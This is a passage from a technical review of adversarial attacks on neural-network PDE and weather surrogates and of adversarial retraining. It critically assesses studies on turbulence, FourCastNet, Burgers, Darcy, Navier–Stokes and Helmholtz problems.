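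Dai and colleagues therefore keep the solver out of the search. They start from a training state x and look for a perturbation δ whose norm is exactly 5% of the norm of x, about the size of the U-Net's error after one step. With h(x) = F(x) − x for the change that the network predicts, they use three objectives:

- To provoke freezing, minimize ‖F(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖.
- To provoke excessive amplification, maximize ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.
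- To provoke unphysical output, maximize log r + |log(E₁/E₀)|. Here r measures how far the output is from incompressible (the mean of (∇·u)² divided by the mean of |∇u|²), and E₀ and E₁ are the energies before and after the step.

Each search uses one of these objectives and takes 30 gradient steps. After every step, it removes from δ the frequencies that the solver can't represent and any part that would compress the fluid, then rescales δ to 5%. This ensures that the perturbed input is always a velocity field the solver can start from.

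The solver runs only after the search has finished, once for each state, and computes the next four frames. The 66 states in the main set therefore need 66 short simulations, whereas a search that ran the solver at each of its 30 steps would need almost 2,000. Dai and colleagues also collected 176 states in other ways, mainly from the surrogate's own rollouts. Finding and labelling all 242 took about as long as two of the 48 training epochs, and most of that time went into the gradient search on the network.

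None of the three objectives measures the surrogate's error directly, so a high score needs interpretation. A prediction that hardly changes from the previous step is almost certainly wrong, because the real flow changes by at least 10% per step. Any compression in the output is also an error, because the solver's output has practically none. But removing the compression doesn't fix the rollout. When Dai and colleagues corrected every output of the U-Net to be incompressible, the rollout blew up at step 14 instead of step 13.

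The amplification objective is harder to interpret because it also rewards correct damping. The solver removes about 58% of random noise in one step, so a perfect surrogate would score at least 0.58 on such a perturbation. A score points to a defect only if it is well above what the solver would produce.

Dai and colleagues collect these states as training examples, so they judge the search by how much it helps retraining, which the next section covers. The simulations at the end would also give the re-solved error ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖ at every state they found. Comparing this error across the objectives would show which objective finds the largest errors.

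They did try maximizing the re-solved error of a single step, with the solver inside the search, and found the resulting states less useful for training. But they treated the solver's output as a constant when computing the gradient, the same shortcut that misdirected Sun's search on Burgers. It is especially harmful for a surrogate that takes short steps. F and G both return something close to their input, so shifting the input by a small multiple of the current error shifts both outputs by about the same amount, and their difference barely changes. With the solver's output held constant, the gradient includes only the surrogate's shift, so it predicts an increase in error that mostly does not occur. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a search that uses the full gradient would find useful training states.

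### Attacks on weather models

FourCastNet is a global weather surrogate that combines Fourier layers with a vision transformer. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European weather centre ECMWF, and produces a week-long forecast on a 0.25-degree grid in under two seconds. Zhang and colleagues, whose airfoil experiment is described in the previous section, also attacked a published, pretrained version of this model.

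They used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.05, which they describe as a change of roughly 5%, and compared it with random changes of +0.05 or −0.05. The attack produced wind patterns that were absent from the recorded weather, the unperturbed forecast and the forecast with random noise. It also raised the root-mean-square error in a comparison across 20 variables, including wind, temperature, pressure and humidity.

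The experiment measures error against the weather that followed the original state, so these are fixed-reference errors. It shows that an attacker who controls the input data can spoil the forecast, but not how much of the damage a physical weather model would have avoided.

The comparison with random noise doesn't settle this. Independent noise at neighbouring grid points mostly cancels out or dissipates in a real fluid, whereas a coherent pattern can survive and grow. In the turbulence solver of Dai and colleagues, one step reduced random noise to 42% of its size but slightly enlarged a perturbation that had the same distribution over scales as the flow. An exact model would therefore also react much more strongly to a well-chosen pattern than to noise of equal size. (The limit of 1.4 from the airfoil experiment doesn't apply here, because a weather state has millions of entries instead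 of two coordinates.)

Zhang and colleagues contrast the network with classical algorithms, in which they say small input changes typically lead to acceptable changes in the output. This contrast fits weather poorly, because numerical weather models are also chaotic. If small errors double every two days, a 5% difference grows to 20% after four days and 57% after a week, whichever model makes the forecast.

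The sign method also changes each value separately, ignoring the links between variables. Away from the equator, large-scale winds roughly balance the pressure differences around them, and the method upsets that balance. A physical model started from such a state would lose much of the imbalance as fast-moving waves within hours. FourCastNet's training data probably contains few such states, so its forecast may well be wrong, but the error would come from an unnatural input. A search could avoid this problem by using only balanced perturbations, much as the turbulence search keeps its fields incompressible.

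More recent attacks aim to produce a specific forecast rather than large errors in general. *FABLE* (2025) presents a localized, targeted attack on weather models that must leave the original input largely intact. A targeted attack minimizes the distance between the model's forecast and the one the attacker wants, so its success doesn't by itself imply a surrogate error.

In the conference poster *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) use adversarial attacks to generate high-resolution tropical cyclones. Surrogate errors would be a nuisance in this application, because a meteorologist would learn nothing about real storms from a cyclone that exists only because the network is wrong. It would therefore be worth repeating at least some of the cases with a physical model.

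### The older search for fastest-growing perturbations

Meteorologists were searching for influential initial perturbations long before neural surrogates existed. They wanted to know which small uncertainties in today's weather could do most damage to a forecast a day or two ahead. If D is the Jacobian of the physical model over that period, the search maximizes

‖Dδ‖ / ‖δ‖

The norm usually measures energy, so that wind in metres per second and temperature in degrees can be added together. Each iteration of the method runs the linearized model forward once and its adjoint once. A gradient search on the prediction change performs the same iteration near δ = 0, with the surrogate's JᵀJ in place of DᵀD. Weather services have used the resulting patterns to start ensemble forecasts, whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is.

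A simple example shows how the meteorological search differs from a search for surrogate error. Suppose the atmosphere enlarges pattern A tenfold and leaves pattern B unchanged, while a surrogate enlarges A tenfold and B fourfold. The meteorological search and a search for the largest change in the surrogate's prediction both pick A. But a 1% perturbation of A changes both the true weather and the forecast by 10%, so it adds no error. A 1% perturbation of B changes the weather by 1% and the forecast by 4%, which adds an error of 3 percentage points. Only the re-solved search targets this error. A developer who wants to fix the surrogate therefore needs to find B, although A is more useful to a forecaster deciding how far to trust tomorrow's forecast.

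Surrogates make the older search easier because automatic differentiation supplies their derivatives without a hand-written adjoint. Froelich and Engelke note recent interest in using AI weather models this way to compute how sensitive a forecast is to its initial conditions. But a surrogate's derivatives can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate, as Yao and colleagues showed for design optimization, and the computed sensitivities would then be wrong too.

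Dai and colleagues got the growth factor of 1.036 in the table above from a related search on their turbulence solver. The solver has no adjoint, so they used only forward runs. They perturbed the state, advanced it one step, rescaled the difference and repeated the process, for 14 rounds in all. This method tends to find a pattern that keeps its shape as it grows, which may not be the pattern that grows most in one step. For example, repeatedly applying the map (x, y) → (0.9x + 2y, 0.5y) leads to the direction (1, 0), in which a perturbation shrinks by 10% per step, although a perturbation in the direction (0, 1) doubles in one step.

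The true worst factor must be higher than 1.036, at least for some states, because growth by a factor of e in 23 steps averages 4.4% per step, more than the 3.6% in the supposed worst direction. How much higher is unknown without an adjoint, so the contrast with the U-Net's 2.86 may be smaller than it appears.

Dai and colleagues also compared the directions and found that the cosine between a network's steepest direction and the solver's never exceeded 0.004. They conclude that the networks' weak directions aren't the physical ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The turbulence also looks statistically the same everywhere in the box, so the two searches could find the same kind of structure in different places and still give a cosine near zero. A more direct test would be to apply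 the network's worst perturbation to the solver and measure how much it grows there.

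## Retraining on the failures that a search finds

Once a search has found inputs on which a surrogate fails, the developer can train the surrogate on them. The retrained surrogate will have other weak points, so the developer searches again. This procedure is called adversarial training.

1. Train the surrogate on ordinary inputs.
2. Search for allowed perturbations δ that raise the current surrogate's error.
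3. Run the solver on each perturbed input a + δ to get its correct solution, the label.
4. Train the surrogate on the new pairs, with or without ordinary ones.
5. Return to step 2, because the surrogate has changed.

Written as a formula, the loop looks for network weights θ that minimize a worst-case error averaged over ordinary inputs a:

min_θ average_a [ max_δ ‖F(a + δ) − G(a + δ)‖² ]

Step 3 has no counterpart in image classification, where the original label still applies.

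### Labels and their cost

A developer could label the perturbed input with the old solution G(a) instead of running the solver again. If the true map is G(a) = 3a, this teaches the surrogate to return 3 for an input of 1.1, when the correct output is 3.3. Sun tried this on Burgers' equation with random perturbations. After retraining with old labels, a new attack raised the squared error by 0.0428, compared with 0.00916 before any retraining. After retraining with new solver labels, the increase was 0.00800.

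The error in an old label depends on the perturbation. In the turbulence simulations of Dai and colleagues, one solver step removes most small-scale noise, so the old label is nearly right for a noisy input. The same step barely shrinks a perturbation that resembles the surrogate's error, so the old label is wrong by almost the whole perturbation. The U-Net mentioned earlier that reached twenty times the correct enstrophy was trained on states with this second kind of perturbation, paired with old labels.

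Searching for failures can take much longer than computing new labels. In Sun's Burgers timings, one pass over the training data took 1.1 seconds with random perturbations and old labels, and 10.5 seconds with random perturbations and new solves. With a full-gradient search it took 178 seconds, because every search step runs the solver forwards and backwards. With a slow solver, computing the labels alone can take too long. For the heat exchanger, 1,000 labels would take 750 to 1,500 hours in sequence.

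Four recent designs deal with this cost differently:

| | Search during training | Solver runs during training | Test of the retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | gradient search on the re-solved error | every search step, plus the labels | new gradient searches with several objectives |
| *Beyond Uniform Sampling* | differential evolution over a smooth bump | the labels, plus any runs the search needs | a new search of the same kind |
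| Huang and colleagues | gradient search on the PDE residual | none | perturbations found on a different network |
| Dai and colleagues | gradient search on the network alone, among other sources | one short run per state | long rollouts from unperturbed states |

The last column matters because retraining can move a weakness instead of removing it. If a surrogate fails at δ = 0.3 and retraining shifts the failure to δ = 0.5, a test that reuses the old perturbation will miss it. A convincing test has to search the retrained surrogate again, preferably with more steps or a different method.

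### Solver-labelled retraining on Burgers and Darcy

Sun retrained FNOs on attacked inputs only. On Burgers, retraining with the full-gradient search cut the attack-induced rise in squared error from 0.00916 to 0.00306, averaged over 25 inputs. Retraining with searches on the prediction change and the fixed-reference error left it at 0.00584 and 0.00562, respectively. The networks did not all train for the same length of time, so the comparison is approximate.

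A second set of Burgers tests used seven gradient searches to attack each network. The next table gives mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁶, each averaged over 50 inputs. "Worst" is the highest average among the seven searches, and shifted inputs come from distributions other than the training distribution.

| Retraining data | Ordinary inputs, no attack | Ordinary inputs, worst | Shifted inputs, no attack | Shifted inputs, worst |
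|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 273 | 894 | 1,458 |
| Search on prediction change | 1.1 | 20.6 | 506 | 873 |
| Search on fixed-reference error | 3.4 | 30.4 | 554 | 935 |
| Re-solved error, solver gradient blocked | 2.6 | 28.7 | 463 | 788 |
| Re-solved error, full gradient | 6.5 | 13.8 | 138 | 272 |
| Random perturbations with solver labels | 0.64 | 6.8 | 398 | 770 |

On ordinary inputs, random perturbations with solver labels gave the lowest error, both without an attack and under the worst attack. The full-gradient search gave twice the worst-case error and ten times the error without an attack, although it needs about 17 times as much computation per pass. On shifted inputs, however, its worst-case error was about a third of the random method's. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the user expects inputs from outside the training distribution.

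Some of the improvement over the original network probably has nothing to do with attacks. On ordinary inputs, every retrained network had a lower error under its worst attack than the original had without one, so the original seems to have been far from fully trained. The tests didn't include a network that was only trained for longer on new, unperturbed inputs, so they don't show how much of the gain that would have produced.

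The full gradient has clearer support in a comparison at equal training time. After 7.4 hours, the mean relative error over 50 shifted data sets was 2.3% for the full gradient, 4.0% with the solver's gradient blocked and 4.3% for the prediction change. (The blocked search hardly raises the error on Burgers, as described earlier, but its inputs still come with correct labels and so remain useful for training.)

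The Darcy results are more mixed. Over 2,500 inputs from shifted data sets, full-gradient retraining reduced the attack-induced rise in squared error from 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, while the other methods left it between 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. But in a separate test on 20 ordinary inputs without an attack, full-gradient retraining gave a mean squared error of 0.64 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the original network's 0.63 × 10⁻⁷. Every other form of retraining reduced it to between 0.23 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.31 × 10⁻⁷.

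Sun then attacked the Darcy networks with eight searches, each allowed to flip 437 cells. Against the strongest search, which uses the full gradient, the network retrained on that search had an error of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the network retrained with the random method and 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original network. Against six of the other seven searches, however, the network retrained on the full-gradient search was less accurate than the original.

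The same network even became more fragile by one local measure, the largest rate at which F − G can change with the input, which rose from 0.00127 to 0.00235. That rate ignores the error already present, whereas a small attack raises the squared error most by enlarging that existing error. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions, so anyone claiming improved robustness needs to specify which one improved.

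These tests are stronger than the training search in some respects. On Burgers they took 100 steps, while Sun's timing runs for training used 10, and they covered several objectives. They also attacked each retrained network directly. Full-gradient retraining moved the most damaging Burgers perturbations to higher frequencies, so reusing perturbations from the original network would have missed them. But all of the searches use gradients, so they could miss large errors in a network whose gradients are erratic or nearly flat. A gradient-free search such as differential evolution might find those errors.

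### Six rounds on Navier–Stokes

The same method is barely practical for a two-dimensional flow. Sun estimates that one pass over 1,150 Navier–Stokes training examples takes 21 hours on one graphics card, so 500 passes would take 446 days. He stopped after six rounds of full-gradient retraining and compared the retrained network with the original on many data sets.

The error at the last frame fell in 364 (91%) of a selected group of 402 data sets with random initial fields, and in 366 (76%) of the full group of 482. It therefore fell in only two of the 80 data sets left out of the selection, and the other 78 make up most of the 116 in the full group where it did not fall. In the broadest collection, the error fell in 1,015 of 1,442 data sets (70%).

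The broadest figure is probably the fairest summary, and it still suggests that retraining helped more often than it hurt. The study measured these errors on prepared data sets, not under a new attack. It also didn't retrain a Navier–Stokes network on random perturbations with solver labels, the method that did so well on ordinary Burgers inputs. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the search contributed little beyond extra training data.

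### A bottleneck that filters the input

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* combines retraining with a change to the network. It tests this combination on the Burgers problem with the smooth bump described earlier and measures the re-solved error.

Training starts with 50 ordinary examples. Each round attacks the current DeepONet and adds 20 solver-labeled examples, until the training set has 600. At first, at least 40% of the new examples in each round are ordinary. If the error on ordinary inputs grows by more than 10% from one round to the next, this share rises by ten percentage points. If the error shrinks by more than 10% and is below 5%, the share falls by five points. The rule is meant to prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy that Sun saw on Darcy.

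The change to the network is a filter in front of the branch network, which replaces the input a by

ã = w · D(a) + (1 − w) · a

Here D compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers and expands them again, and w is a trained weight between 0 and 1. The compression should discard perturbations that don't resemble the training inputs.

| Strategy | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
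| Ordinary data | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% random bumps, 40% ordinary data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Ordinary data with the filter | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Attack-driven data | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Attack-driven data with the filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

In the last row, the average error under attack, 0.83%, is lower than the ordinary average, 1.21%. The search can choose a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so the worst error for an input is at least as large as its ordinary error. Either the two columns use different inputs, or the search didn't find the worst bump. The combined method may still be the best of the five, but 0.83% isn't a reliable estimate of its worst-case error.

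The networks may also have received unequal amounts of training. Growing the attack-driven dataset from 50 to 600 examples takes 28 rounds, each with 100 more passes over the data collected so far. If the networks without attack-driven data were trained for only the 200 passes that the paper gives for initial training, the attack-driven networks processed about eight times as many examples, counting repeats. This extra training could explain part of the drop in ordinary error from 3.27% to 1.69%.

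The limit of 600 simulations applies only to training examples. If the search measures the re-solved error of every candidate, it needs many more solver runs. Even ten candidates in each of its 30 generations would take 300 runs for one input in one round. That is practical with a fast solver for Burgers' equation, but not with a three-dimensional flow solver.

The filter's benefit more likely comes from easier training or better generalization than from removing noise, as the filtered network's lower error on ordinary inputs also suggests. The paper describes the filter as a way to suppress high-frequency perturbations, but over 99% of the bump's energy lies at four periods or fewer, the same frequencies that make up the ordinary inputs. Removing the bump would also cause an error, because most of it survives in the true solution at t = 1.

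The final test ran a new search against each trained network, but it again used differential evolution over the same family of bumps as in training, with 40 generations instead of 30. All the results come from single runs. The paper calls for tests with attacks not used in training, such as PGD, which could show whether the network has learned to handle perturbations in general or only bumps of this width.

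### Why a surrogate should not simply be less sensitive

Penalizing the prediction change, ‖F(a + δ) − F(a)‖, during training makes the surrogate less sensitive and needs no labels, so it avoids new solves. However, the penalty also discourages changes in the prediction that are physically correct.

The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = f, is a good example. It describes steady waves driven by a source f, and the solver multiplies each mode of the source by a gain g. When κ is close to the frequency of a mode, the system is near resonance and g is large. Suppose a surrogate multiplies the same mode by h. Training on the squared error plus a penalty of strength μ on the surrogate's own response minimizes

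(h − g)² + μh²

The minimum is at h = g/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.1, the surrogate's response is 9% too weak, however much data it trains on. The absolute error is largest near resonance, where an engineer most needs the correct response.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in StablePDENet by penalizing the change in the PDE residual r instead:

‖r(a + δ) − r(a)‖² / (‖δ‖² + 10⁻⁶)

In the Helmholtz example, putting the predicted mode into the equation leaves a residual of (h/g − 1)f. Changing f by δ therefore changes the residual by (h/g − 1)δ, which is zero when h = g. The penalty now favours the correct gain instead of a small one.

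For a linear equation Au = Ba, they prove that the sensitivity of F − G is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ times the sensitivity of the residual. This guarantee weakens near resonance. Among the ten modes in their tests, the largest true gain is 0.031 at κ = 3.5π and 0.53 near resonance, at κ = 3π + 0.1, so the same residual sensitivity allows the error to be about 17 times as sensitive near resonance. The trained network's largest gain there was 0.51, close to the true value.

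Their surrogate is a DeepONet that learns from the residual and needs no solver labels. After 5,000 ordinary training steps, a 40-step gradient search finds perturbations that raise the squared residual. The network then trains for 1,000 steps on this perturbed batch before the next search, so a run of 50,000 training steps needs only 45 searches. The next table compares relative errors, averaged over five runs, for ordinary inputs and for perturbed inputs at the larger of two test budgets. The solver recomputed the reference solution for every perturbed input.

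| Equation | No attacks in training: ordinary, perturbed | Attacks only: ordinary, perturbed | Attacks and penalty: ordinary, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2%, 106% | 2.0%, 9.6% | 2.3%, 4.3% |
| Poisson | 6.6%, 1,560% | 2.6%, 7.9% | 1.5%, 4.5% |
| Burgers, ν = 0.01 | 6.4%, 89% | 7.3%, 28% | 7.2%, 16% |
| Helmholtz, κ = 3.5π | 33%, 37% | 9.0%, 8.5% | 6.5%, 6.1% |

The Poisson network's error is so large because ordinary training hardly constrains its response to most changes in its input. The network receives each source as values at 100 sensors, but the training sources are all cubic polynomials, which have only four coefficients. Under the test perturbations, its output changed about 1,270 times as much as the true solution. Training with attacks and the penalty reduced this factor to 3.4, which is still too high.

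However, Huang and colleagues searched for perturbations that damage the network without adversarial training, then applied the same perturbations to all three networks. The paper describes this as a common stability test, not a worst-case test of each model. The errors of 4% to 16% in the last column are therefore lower bounds on what a direct attack could achieve. The comparison between the two retrained networks is fairer because neither was the target. In that comparison, the penalty reduced the perturbed error on all four equations.

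### Attacked turbulence states

A step-by-step surrogate produces unfamiliar inputs for itself during a rollout, so a natural way to retrain it is to run it, collect the states it visits, and have the solver compute the correct next state for each. Dai and colleagues also add states from the previous section's attacks on the network, and ordinary states perturbed in two ways, along a direction that the solver amplifies and along one that it strongly damps.

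They fine-tuned their turbulence U-Net on different collections and measured how many steps a rollout lasted before it blew up or froze:

| Fine-tuning data | Steps before failure |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Ordinary training data again | 38 |
| New ordinary solver data, matched in amount | 47 |
| Only states that the surrogate visits | 86 |
| All three kinds of state | 721 |

The full collection extended a rollout from about one turnover time to 36. The best existing method tested lasted at most 110 steps. Adding new ordinary data helped little, which is good evidence that the choice of states matters more than the number of labels.

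Training only on visited states prevented blow-up for a long time but did not prevent freezing. The energy stayed in its normal range for 674 steps, but the flow stopped changing at step 86. The surrogate trained on the full collection lasted more than eight times as long. This gain can't be credited to the attacks alone, because the full collection also includes the states perturbed along the solver's directions. Dai and colleagues say the different kinds of state play complementary roles in preventing blow-up and freezing.

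The full collection includes visited states from steps 4 to 32 of a rollout. When the researchers added states from steps 64 and 96, the freezing returned with every random seed. A state can apparently be so far from real turbulence that a correct label no longer helps the network.

The improvement carried over to a second flow regime and partly to a network with Fourier layers. The fine-tuned U-Net also had the lowest error at step 15, so it became more stable without losing short-term accuracy.

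Long rollouts differ from the attacks used in training and are a demanding test, because the network's errors feed back into its input over hundreds of steps. But they start from unperturbed states, so they don't measure how the retrained network responds to an adversary with access to it. A direct check would run the three attack objectives again on the retrained network and use the solver to measure the re-solved error at the states they find. This should take little time compared with training, as the original search and labelling did.
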